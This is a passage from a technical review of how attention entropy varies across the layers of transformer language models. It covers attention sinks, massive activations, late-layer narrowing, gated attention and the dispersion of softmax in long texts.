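| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 and 24.0 | 25.0 and 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 37.0 and 32.0 | 32.0 and 27.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5 and 47.0 | 46.0 and 50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (long documents) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 13.6 and 12.2 | 12.6 and 14.5 |
| RULER (facts hidden in long texts) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 and 72.0 | 74.0 and 84.0 |

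Without the broad heads, the model lost about four fifths of its score on both sets of mathematics problems and almost two thirds on MMLU, but only 15 per cent on retrieving hidden facts. Without the narrow heads, its score stayed within the range of the random sets on all five tasks.

The broad heads' depth could also explain the damage from removing them. Three of the four are in layer 1, and none of the random sets includes more than one head from that layer. One random set also includes the broad head from layer 2, although Chen and colleagues state that they drew these sets from the remaining heads. With that set removed, the model scored 24 on MATH-500 and 32 on GSM8K, close to the intact model's scores. Most of the damage must come from removing the three heads in layer 1, or from removing all four together.

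Removing two of the model's most sharply focused late heads does not measurably hurt its performance. But the last four layers contain 64 heads, so this result doesn't show whether the model needs late attention as a whole.

Another experiment in the same paper compares broad and narrow heads in the last layer. Chen and colleagues trained versions of their 573-million-parameter model in which two heads of one layer run a second time, reading the updated state and adding their output again. They repeated either the two broadest heads in the layer or the two narrowest, and measured perplexity, a next-token prediction score where lower is better. The ordinary model scored 23.97.

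| Layer with repeated heads | Two broadest heads | Two narrowest heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.45 | 23.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 23.49 | 23.51 | 0.02 |
| 16 (last) | 23.50 | 23.80 | 0.29 |

Repeating the broad heads helped more than repeating the sharply focused ones at every depth, and by far the most in the last layer. The opposite result would have been more likely if the final layer worked mainly through sharply focused heads. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the difference. The experiment also measures how much repeating a head helps, which may not match how much the model relies on that head without repetition.

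Chen and colleagues themselves cite some evidence on the other side. A pruning method called HIES removes heads with high entropy, and its developers report stable performance. Chen and colleagues object that the developers validated it only on sentiment classification, a simple task that may not need information from all over the text.

### Attention received by each token

Larger decoders show a comparable pattern on a different measure. *Value Residual Learning for Alleviating Attention Concentration in Transformers* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of "concentration - dispersion - concentration" from the first layers to the last in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

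Their measure starts from the tokens that receive attention. For a text of *T* tokens, they average the weight that token *j* receives over all query positions, and then take the entropy of these averages:

$$b_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=j}^{T}a_{ij},\qquad e=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}b_j\ln b_j$$

The accompanying text wrongly says that a higher value of *e* means more clustering on specific tokens. The formula implies the reverse: if every position gave all its weight to the first token, $b_1$ would be 1 and *e* would be 0. A caption to the curves gives the usual reading, that lower entropy means more focused attention. A reader who followed the text instead would wrongly conclude from the curves that attention disperses in the last layers.

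Zhou and colleagues also describe attention in the initial layers as relatively dispersed, even though their sequence begins with concentration. The two descriptions are consistent if the sequence refers to the direction of change, so that dispersion falls, rises and falls again. That would roughly match the profiles from Qwen and Llama, but with one rise fewer than they have.

Even on the correct reading, the measure can differ greatly from ordinary attention entropy. If every position puts all its weight on the token just before it, each position's attention is as narrow as possible and has an entropy of 0. But since every position attends to a different token, the received attention is spread almost evenly over the text, and in a text of 2,048 tokens *e* is close to its maximum of 7.62 nats. *e* is low only when many positions attend to the same few tokens.

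Late concentration in this sense means that positions attend to the same tokens. Zhou and colleagues note that attention often clusters on the first token, which suggests that their curves largely reflect attention sinks. They also average over every position in the text, so the curves are little guide to the final position.

To reduce this concentration, they trained models in which each later layer adds the first layer's value vectors to its own before attention combines them. In these models, late attention was more evenly distributed, the first token received less of it, and prediction improved at every size they tried. In an eight-layer model, the loss on unseen text fell from 2.739 to 2.712. Good prediction apparently doesn't require concentrated late attention in models of this size. The more even attention may not be the reason for the improvement, though, because the change also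 gives late layers direct access to information from the first layer.

### Similar models with different profiles

Nishat and colleagues fine-tuned three models on grid puzzles, in which the model must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. They trained one version of each model on small grids and another on large ones. For the entropy profiles, they chose two puzzles, one small and one large, that all three models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones.

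In Qwen3-1.7B, entropy over the test puzzle began between 4 and 4.4 nats, or roughly 55 to 80 effective tokens, and fell in the final layers. Chen and colleagues found a final decline in the same model family and size, so the narrowing appears both at the end of ordinary prompts and across the tokens of a puzzle. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, entropy began at 5.5 to 6 nats, dropped quickly to between 2 and 3, and fell markedly again around layer 20.

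The two versions of Qwen3-1.7B had nearly identical attention profiles, even though only one solved the selected puzzles. The average sharpness of attention therefore does not distinguish success from failure in this model.

The largest contrast occurred in T5Gemma, in which an encoder processes the whole input and a decoder then generates the answer, using cross-attention to read from the encoder. After fine-tuning on small grids, the entropy of its cross-attention stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the stack. After fine-tuning on large grids, it fell sharply from the middle layers onwards and reached about 1 nat, or 2.7 effective tokens, by the end. The architecture, query position and measure were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from fine-tuning. This suggests that late narrowing is not a fixed property of an architecture.

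The paper's summary describes T5Gemma as retaining diffuse attention, but this is true only of the version trained on small grids.

Nishat and colleagues warn that these profiles describe selected diagnostic cases and are not estimates for puzzles in general. The T5Gemma result comes from two puzzles chosen because they separate the versions, so it shows that such a contrast can occur, but not how common it is.

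They also tested which parts of the prompt the models relied on by blocking attention to the instructions, the worked examples or the test grid in windows of five layers and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changed. In Qwen3-1.7B, attention to the worked examples lowered that probability in early layers and raised it from about layer 13 onwards. In T5Gemma, cross-attention to the examples raised it in roughly layers 3 to 17. They point out that T5Gemma's attention was diffuse even though the model clearly depended on the examples, so broad attention does not show that a model is ignoring its context.

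### Why the profiles disagree

| Study | Model | Query position | Measure | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | All | Entropy of each head | Very broad heads found especially in lower layers |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Classification token | Entropy, layer average | Broad, at 3.89 nats in the last layer |
| Ballout and colleagues | BERT-base, tuned on arithmetic | Not separated | Entropy of each head | Narrow up to layer 11, broad in layer 12 |
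| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B | Final position | Normalised entropy, layer average | Rise, then final decline |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | All | Entropy of attention received | Concentration after dispersion |
| Nishat and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, tuned on puzzles | Test puzzle | Entropy, layer average | Decline |
| Nishat and colleagues | T5Gemma, tuned on small grids | First output position | Entropy of cross-attention | Broad through much of the stack |
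| Nishat and colleagues | T5Gemma, tuned on large grids | First output position | Entropy of cross-attention | Narrow, at about 1 nat |

The clearest difference is between BERT and the decoders, but they differ in both architecture and training. BERT's positions can attend in both directions, and its training included a judgement about the whole input. A decoder attends only backwards and learns to predict the next token, for which one or two earlier words may be enough. The explanation Clark and colleagues give for BERT's last layer is based on the training task. T5Gemma is also evidence for the role of training, since its late attention can be broad or narrow within one design. Architecture may still contribute, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports a difference in late layers between models with and without rotary position encoding, which marks the position of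 tokens by rotating their queries and keys.

The task alone cannot explain the results for BERT, because attention in the last layer was also broad on the arithmetic problems, which have a one-digit answer that often appears in the input. In a classifier of this kind, only the classification token's attention in the last layer can affect the answer, but Ballout and colleagues do not show that token's entropy separately. If their figures average over all positions, the breadth of layer 12 could come almost entirely from other tokens' attention, which has no influence on the output.

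BERT also provides the only direct evidence here on how much the choice of position matters. Clark and colleagues found that attention from the classification token was about as narrow as the average over all positions in most layers, but not in the last one. An average over positions can therefore be accurate for most layers and still mislead in the last, where only one position affects the output.

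Sinks are another source of disagreement, because they can hide how a head's attention is spread over the rest of the text. Suppose a head in a decoder puts 80 per cent of its weight on the first token and spreads the remainder with an entropy of 4 nats, equivalent to about 55 equally weighted tokens. Its total entropy is 1.30 nats. If a later head puts only 40 per cent on the first token and spreads the remainder with an entropy of 2 nats, equivalent to about seven tokens, its total entropy is higher, at 1.87 nats, even though its attention to the rest of the text is much narrower.

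The rise that Chen and colleagues found in deep layers could therefore mean that heads were putting less weight on the sink, and the final decline could mean that they were putting more weight on it again. The averages include the sink, so they are equally compatible with attention to the text actually broadening and then narrowing.

### How general is late narrowing?

The evidence that attention narrows in the last layers is strongest for small and medium-sized decoders, when attention is averaged over heads and the last layers are compared with those shortly before them. Six decoder-only models show this narrowing on at least one measure. Three of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the largest, Qwen1.5-MoE, has about 14.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.7 billion for each token. The evidence includes measurements at the final position over a large number of prompts for only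 three of the six models, all from Chen and colleagues.

Even in those three models, attention does not narrow steadily, because entropy rises twice between the first layer and the last. Their profiles also don't show that the last layer must be the narrowest. Late narrowing is not a general rule for transformers, since BERT doesn't show it, and T5Gemma suggests that fine-tuning can produce it but doesn't always.

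Anyone who wants to rely on narrow late attention, for example to store fewer tokens for the last layers, should therefore measure it in the model and on the kind of text they plan to use, as the *CAKE* method does.

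## Which tokens receive the concentrated attention?

A narrow head in a decoder's late layers may concentrate its attention on a sink, on a fixed position (such as the current token's), or on a token it finds by its content. Only the third kind of head attends selectively. Most of the narrow late heads that researchers have described attend to sinks or fixed positions. But attention to content words rises in the last layers of one Llama model, and attention in another model's last layer stays narrow even without sinks.

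### Three destinations with the same entropy

A head that puts all its weight on one token at every position has an entropy of 0, whichever token that is. A sink head attends to the first token, an identity head to the token at the current position, and a previous-token head to the one before it. A content head might attend to the latest name of a country, wherever that name stands. Entropy can't distinguish these four heads if each puts all its weight on one token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* acknowledges the same problem for its own mixing score, which is low for sinks, identity heads and previous-token heads alike.

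| Destination | Where the weight goes | What the head adds at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | The same token from every position | Very little, and nearly the same in every text |
| Fixed position | A token at a constant distance from the reader | The state of that token, whatever the word is |
| Content | A token that depends on the words in the text | Information that may bear on the prediction |

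Unlike a sink head, an identity head writes something substantial. But at the final position it only transforms what the final token already holds, so it brings in nothing from the rest of the text.

The attention that each token receives helps to separate sinks from fixed positions. The paper takes the entropy of received attention, the quantity *e* that Zhou and colleagues use, and turns it into a concentration score for a text of *T* tokens:

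$$C=1-\frac{e}{\ln T}$$

A head that always attends to the first token has a *C* of 1, and a head in which each token attends only to itself has a *C* of 0. A head that spreads its weight evenly also scores close to 0, so *C* is informative only alongside the ordinary entropy.

Another index in the same paper uses *B*, the average weight on the first token, and *D*, the average weight that positions give to themselves. It combines the ratio *B*/(*B* + *D*) with the total *B* + *D*. A head with *B* = 0.6 and *D* = 0.2 has a ratio of 0.75 and a total of 0.8. Early heads have low totals. In deeper layers, the totals rise and most of the weight goes to the first token, although the middle and late layers also contain identity heads and heads that split their weight between the first token and the position itself.

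Researchers can't identify a content head from either score. They have to look at which words receive the attention weight and check whether the weight follows those words when they change position.

### Why a head on a sink writes almost nothing

Suppose a head puts a share *s* of its weight on the sink. Its output is then

$$s\,u_{\text{sink}}+(1-s)\,\bar u$$

where $u_{\text{sink}}$ is the vector it would write if it read only the sink, and $\bar u$ is the weighted average of the vectors from all other tokens. At *s* = 0.95, the head scales the contribution of the actual text down to a twentieth. Since $u_{\text{sink}}$ is itself short, both terms are small.

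A token with massive activations can have a short value vector because a head reads states after normalisation, which gives every token's state the same length. The value matrix then maps the direction of the first token's state to a short vector. That direction hardly varies from text to text, so the little that the head writes is almost constant.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) uses a probe to test whether sinks collect information about the whole text. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts a text's topic from the state at one position. In all three models tested, it performs at or below chance on the positions that receive the most attention. In Qwen-2.5-3B, its accuracy is 0.22 on these positions, which have attention scores of 0.95 to 0.99. In Mistral-7B, the probe is most accurate, at about 0.40, on positions with attention scores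 below 0.01.

The test covers only topics, so sinks could still hold other information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two rival accounts of sinks: a null position for heads with nothing to read, and a staging area where the model stores information for later use. Short value vectors and the failed probe favour the null position. But *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that weakening sinks moderately in a trained model helps it, while removing them completely harms it, and takes this as a sign that sinks encode useful signals. A null position could also explain the harm, because a head that loses its sink must spread its attention over tokens it would otherwise have ignored.

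### How massive activations produce sinks

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks to massive activations in Llama and Qwen models. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. In the early layers, these transformations turn the state of almost any first token towards the same direction.

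One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward layers, respond very strongly to this direction. For each affected coordinate *k* of the state, the feed-forward output is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s_\star\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the token's normalised state, $s_\star$ is the trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. The square makes the layer highly selective: a token with a tenth of the alignment produces a hundredth of the output. The huge values then stay in the residual stream until another layer cancels them.

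Normalisation then makes these states nearly identical. For example, two tokens with the states (1000, 2, −1, 1) and (1000, −3, 2, 0) become roughly (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.002) and (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0), so their keys are almost the same as well. A head whose queries lie close to this nearly constant key gives it a high score in any text and develops a sink. If a head's queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens, its attention weights depend on the text.

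Sun and colleagues find that between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the vocabulary, depending on the model, develops massive activations when placed first. They conclude that position matters, not the word. However, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* finds that in Llama and Mistral models, moving the start-of-text marker to position 8 moves the sink there, and replacing the marker with a random uncommon token suppresses the sink at position 0. Sun and colleagues' exceptions are mostly characters that seldom appeared in training, so the choice of an uncommon token may explain part of the disagreement.

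Consistent with this account, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tests the link between massive activations and attention sinks with an ablation. In Llama 3 8B, it removes only what the feed-forward layer adds to the first token in the first layer. The first token's norm (the length of its state vector) is then at most twice that of other tokens, and the sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, falls to 0 throughout the model. In Pythia 410M, removing the feed-forward contributions in layers 5 to 7 eliminates the massive activation but not the sinks.

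### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. Their results may explain why Pythia 410M can be an exception.

| Change to the model or its training | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7 | 520 | 9.8 |
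| An element-wise function in place of normalisation | 61.0 | 153 | 10.0 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| A gate on each head, controlled by the current state | 6.4 | 186 | 10.1 |

Changing the normalisation nearly removes the massive activations, while the sinks stay or increase. Training only on predictions with a long context makes the activations ten times larger but removes most sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a change to training suppressed massive activations and left the sinks in place.

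Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, and apparently the usual one in standard models. Removing them from a trained model that relies on them, such as Llama 3 8B, destroys its sinks. A model trained without them can learn to mark the first token in some other way.

Based on the experiment with long contexts, Sun and colleagues also propose that a sink lets a head ignore distant text when it is not useful. They observe that sink heads otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. When they increased the length of each head's key vectors from 8 to 128, the sink rate rose from 4.1 to 46.0 per cent, which they attribute to the extra room for separating the sink's key from the others.

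### Mix, compress, refine

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* bases Mix-Compress-Refine, its account of the whole stack of layers, on the rise and fall of massive activations. Its main measurements cover six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, run on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. It records the sink rate, the norm of the first token and the compression of the states in each layer.

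The first token's norm, the entropy of the states and the sink rate all change at about the same depth. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the norm have a correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy, where low entropy means compression. Their correlation with changes in the sink rate one layer later is weaker, at 0.58.

The stronger correlation has a mathematical basis. Let *c* be the squared norm of the first token divided by the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The paper proves a bound implying that a single direction accounts for at least *c*/(*c* + 1) of the total squared norm of the states. In a text of 100 tokens where every token but the first has a norm of 1, this guaranteed share is 99.99 per cent if the first token's norm is 1,000, but only about 50 per cent if it is 10. Massive activations must therefore compress the states, but no such theorem establishes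 that they must produce sinks.

The account divides the model into three phases:

- **Mixing, up to about 20 per cent of the depth.** Heads spread their weight widely, and the mixing score is above 0.7, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. In some models, this phase lasts for only one layer.
- **Compression, from about 20 to 85 per cent.** The first token develops its massive activation, sinks take over, and the mixing score drops to between 0.3 and 0.4.
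- **Refinement, from about 85 per cent to the end.** The ratio of the first token's norm to the norms of other tokens falls from over 1,000 to under 10. Heads move from sinks to sharp local patterns, including identity and previous-token heads.

Much of the fall in the ratio comes from the other tokens, whose norms begin to rise 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the layers. The pattern varies in Gemma 7B, where all tokens start with high norms and the model creates the disparity by shrinking the norms of all but the first. Gemma 7B also has identity heads in both its early and late layers.

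Not every model moves to local patterns in its late layers. Bloom 1.7B returns to broader mixing at the end. It is also the only one of the six models without rotary position encoding, which favours heads that attend to fixed positions. That may explain the difference, but with only one such model, other causes, such as its training data, remain possible.

The paper also proposes that late heads focus on "a few task-relevant tokens". Its measurements support the claim that attention is narrow and local, but not that it falls on relevant tokens. A previous-token head, for example, attends to the previous token whether or not that token is useful. The mixing score also does not measure the final position separately.

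### Better predictions at the same depth

Part of the evidence for refinement comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the hidden state after each layer. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity of these intermediate predictions falls from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. In several models, it falls most sharply in the last phase, where local heads become common.

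Other tasks show different patterns. On multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stays mostly flat for the first 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, then rises steeply. A simple classifier trained on each layer's states did best at 25 to 75 per cent of the depth and got worse in later layers. The late layers thus seem to turn general information about the text into a prediction of the next token.

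Sharp late heads and better predictions occur at the same depth, but the paper does not test whether one leads to the other. Its ablation removes the massive activation on the first token, not attention in the late layers, and it reports the effect on norms, compression and sinks rather than on predictions. Late feed-forward layers also change the state at these depths, and the logit lens measures the combined effect of those layers and the heads.

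The method may exaggerate gains in the late layers. The output layer was trained on final states, so an earlier state can contain the right information in a form the output layer cannot decode. To check this, the researchers repeated the multiple-choice tests on three models with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction at each layer, and found no meaningful difference. They do not report the same check for perplexity.

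### Do sinks disappear before the output?

Sun and colleagues found that some layers cancel massive activations by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In all seven models they examined, these layers are among the last four. In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation happens in the last feed-forward layer, after every head has read the first token. In Llama 2 7B, it happens one layer earlier, so only the heads of the last layer read a first token without its massive activation.

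This timing makes it hard to explain the shift of attention away from sinks by falling norm ratios alone. Normalisation treats each token separately, so growth in the norms of other tokens does not change the first token's normalised state, and late heads can compute its key from the same input as middle heads. If late heads attend to it less, the cause must be their own query and key matrices or the changed states of the other tokens.

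Some late heads still concentrate their attention on sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* compared 20,000 web texts and found that the strength of sinks in the middle and last layers depends on the text. In Qwen3-0.6B, the consistently narrow late heads that Chen and colleagues found mostly attended to sinks or nearby tokens.

A weaker sink on the first token does not necessarily leave more attention for content, because other tokens can also act as sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studies 11 model families and finds that further sinks form in the middle layers as the one on the first token weakens. Feed-forward layers create them by turning other tokens towards the direction of the original sink. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) describe Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 as having several anchors that each receive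 10 to 15 per cent of the attention, and note that commas and articles can serve as sinks. Their description of Qwen 2.5 is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.95 and above for a single position in Qwen-2.5-3B. In BERT-type models, they find that attention shifts with depth from a sink on the start token to one on the end token.

Late attention in image models can also be narrow without being local. *Shallow to Deep* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tracks the attention of a token that summarises the picture in the image encoder of vision-language models. At layer 3, its attention is noisy and often falls on edges. It settles on the main objects at layer 9 and on a few "hub" tokens at layer 15. The average distance between a token and what it attends to also rises again in the deep layers, whereas it would fall if the heads were local.

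Zhang and colleagues compare the hubs to attention sinks but believe the hubs gather information about the whole image, so a hub may carry more content than a sink in a language model. The image encoder attends in all directions and does not predict a next token, so although its hubs show where narrow attention can end up, attention in a language decoder may end up elsewhere.

### Attention to content words

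Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, provide more direct evidence about words. They sorted the tokens of each question in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, into three types. In "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the conceptual tokens are "most", "popular", "sport" and "Japan", and the functional tokens are "What", "is", "the" and "in". The question mark and the start-of-text marker count as punctuation. They then measured how much attention each type receives from the first token of the answer in LLaMA 2-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31.

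| Layers | Attention by token type |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Punctuation receives the most |
| 5–16 | Attention shifts towards conceptual tokens |
| 17–27 | The share of conceptual tokens declines |
| 28–31 | The share of conceptual tokens rises again |

Functional tokens receive little attention at any depth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model attends again to the key words of the question just before it produces its output. Attention to these words rises in the last four layers, which closely matches the timing of the refinement phase.

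The shares add up to one, however, and the punctuation group includes the start marker. If late heads put less weight on this sink, the share of conceptual tokens can rise even when the heads don't distinguish content words from other words. Removing the marker and rescaling the remaining weights would show whether this happens. The counts also treat all conceptual tokens alike, so a head that attends to "popular" contributes as much as one that attends to "Japan".

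The query position also matters. In their example, Wu and colleagues measure attention from the answer token "Baseball". If that description is literal, this attention helps to predict the token after "Baseball", not "Baseball" itself. The counts still show that late attention reaches content words, but not that it selects the words the answer is based on.

### Models built to avoid sinks

If heads use sinks in order to write nothing, a model that gives them another way to do so should need fewer sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying the output *Y* of each head by a gate:

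$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here *X* is the normalised state at the reading position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and σ maps each result to a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the output is multiplied by its own gate. When the gates are close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in layer 21 from 83 to 4 per cent. Predictions improved slightly, with perplexity falling from 6.03 to 5.76. The numbers in the attention output had an average size of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The second figure is close to the value in the ordinary model with sinks, which suggests that the gates limit the heads' output as the sinks did.

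The gate has this effect only if it responds to the reading position. When Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead, the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 per cent of the attention. With a gate shared by all heads, it received a similar share, 30.1 per cent.

Unlike the middle layers, the last layer of the ordinary model already tends to attend to individual tokens within the text, and gating strengthens this tendency. The gated model has almost no sinks, so sinks cannot account for all late narrowing. This observation comes from averaged attention maps, and Qiu and colleagues do not establish whether the heads find these tokens by position or by content.

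OpenAI's gpt-oss models take another approach. Each head has an additional learned score *b*, which competes with the scores $z_{ij}$ of the real tokens but has no value vector:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(z_{im})}$$

If eight tokens all score 0 and *b* is 4, they receive 13 per cent of the weight between them, and the head discards the rest. A study of such a model should treat the discarded weight like weight on a sink when calculating entropy.

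Even so, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds sinks on the first token in gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers. These sinks alternate between strong and weak from layer to layer, perhaps because every other layer can read only a local window. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the model still needs the first token to supply a constant vector, which the additional score cannot provide.

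Newer designs also use softmax attention in fewer layers. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Kimi K3 has 69 layers of linear attention, which summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, and 24 gated layers that can attend to the whole text. The usual attention profile would cover only those 24 layers.

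## What makes late attention sharp?

A late head may put most of its weight on a start marker, the current token or the name of a country. In each case, its attention is sharp because one token's score exceeds the others by a wide enough gap. Within one prompt, every layer with full attention attends over the same number of tokens, so if the last layers are narrower than those just before them, the difference must come from their scores.

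### The gap that softmax needs

Suppose a head can read *n* tokens, and one of them scores *d* higher than the rest, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}$$

and the gap needed for a given weight is

$$d=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

For a weight of 0.9 among 1,000 tokens, the two terms are 6.9 and 2.2, so the gap must be 9.1.

| Tokens | Weight at a gap of 9.1 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
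|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 13.7 |

Among 100,000 tokens, the leading token still has about 9,000 times the weight of any other single token, but the others together receive 92 per cent of the total. Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the gap the head needs.

### Why attention disperses in longer texts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a trained transformer cannot go on widening its gaps as the text grows. Let δ be the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, and let θ be the temperature, a number by which softmax divides all scores and which normally equals 1. Every weight then satisfies

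$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta}\le a_j\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

If δ has a ceiling, the largest possible weight shrinks towards zero as *n* increases.

The proof that δ has a ceiling goes layer by layer. A finite vocabulary has a finite number of starting vectors, so they all lie within a bounded region. A feed-forward layer is a continuous function, so it maps that region to another bounded region. Attention takes weighted averages, which cannot lie outside the region that their inputs span. The scores in every layer therefore stay within limits that depend on the model and not on the length of the text. The argument still holds with rotary position encoding, because rotating a query or key does not change its length. The result does not cover heads with a sliding window, for which *n* stops growing, or a temperature of exactly zero, at which the top-scoring token gets all the weight.

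How soon a head's attention must disperse as the context grows depends on the spread between its highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B, with a range from 2.28 to 14.78. In Gemma 7B, the average was 5.82 and the maximum 32.74. With a spread of 5.69, one token in 4,000 can receive at most about 7 per cent of the attention, while with a spread of 14.78 it could receive over 99 per cent. The researchers suggest that noise in the training data keeps the model's weights from growing without limit, and that the gradient for pushing other scores down may vanish once attention is sharp.

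They also trained a small network with a single attention head on sets of at most 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to output the class of the item with the highest priority. They then tested it on larger sets without further training.

| Items in the set | Accuracy with ordinary softmax (%) | Accuracy with adaptive temperature (%) |
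|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 128 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| 512 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

At 16,384 items, accuracy is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the attention maps show the weights spreading towards uniform. Dispersion may not explain the whole decline, however. The two highest priorities are also closer together in larger sets, differing by 0.06 on average among 16 items but by only 0.00006 among 16,384, so the task would become harder even for a head that stayed sharp.

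Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature as a remedy. It measures the entropy of a head's weights and lowers the temperature θ when the entropy is high, which widens every gap. In the earlier example, a temperature of about two thirds would stretch the gap from 9.1 to 13.7 and restore a weight of 0.9 among 100,000 tokens. A temperature of zero would be riskier, because in large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score and would receive all the weight.

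The gains in the table are small but statistically significant for 64 or more items. In a larger test, Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty standard algorithms, such as sorting, and adaptive temperature helped on nearly all of them. They call the method ad hoc because it delays dispersion but the theorem still applies.

Their theorem applies to the last layers as much as to the first, so a late layer whose attention is narrow at 1,000 tokens may not stay narrow at 100,000. The theorem does not predict which layers will disperse sooner. If a model had no residual connections and every position attended to the whole text, one fully dispersed layer would leave every position with the same average state. All scores in the next layer would then be equal, and every later layer would disperse too. Residual connections and the causal mask keep the positions distinct, so later query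 and key matrices can widen the gaps between scores again.

In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li et al. (2025) find that the variance of attention outputs falls as inputs get longer, even in the frontier models of the time. They prove that it falls to zero in the limit if the tokens are independent draws from one distribution and their value vectors average to zero, because averaging over more tokens then cancels more of their differences. Normalising the attention output reduces but does not remove the problem, and it improves accuracy on longer retrieval tasks.

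### Queries, keys and their alignment

The score for a pair of tokens depends on the lengths of the query and key and on the angle φ between them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In a head whose vectors have 64 numbers, each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by 8. If all queries and keys have length 12, a key with a cosine of 0.8 to the query scores 14.4, and a key with a cosine of 0.3 scores 5.4. If one of 1,000 keys has the higher score and the rest have the lower one, the gap of 9 gives that key a weight of 0.89. Halving the query's length would halve the gap and reduce the weight to 0.08. With the original length, raising the key's cosine to 0.9 would increase the weight to 0.98.

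A longer query thus has the same effect as a lower temperature. It sharpens the head's attention without changing how the tokens rank, whereas a change in alignment can also change which token ranks highest. Key length affects each token's score separately, so if two keys point towards the query at the same angle, the longer one has the higher score.

Normalisation limits the length of the states that enter a layer, so the query and key matrices largely determine how long the queries and keys can be. Veličković and colleagues show that the spread cannot exceed twice the product of four quantities: the most the query matrix can stretch a vector, the most the key matrix can stretch one, and the lengths of the longest states on each side. A sharp head therefore needs large query or key weights. It also needs states that line up, because large weights allow a wide spread but don't guarantee one.

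Attention could narrow in late layers because their matrices are larger or because earlier layers have produced states that match more closely. An entropy profile looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require recording the lengths of the queries and keys, and the cosines between them, at each layer. Intervening on single tokens can also help. In Llama 3 8B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) amplified the variance of an arbitrary token by a factor of 30, which raised the attention it received from later tokens.

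### Heads that attend by position

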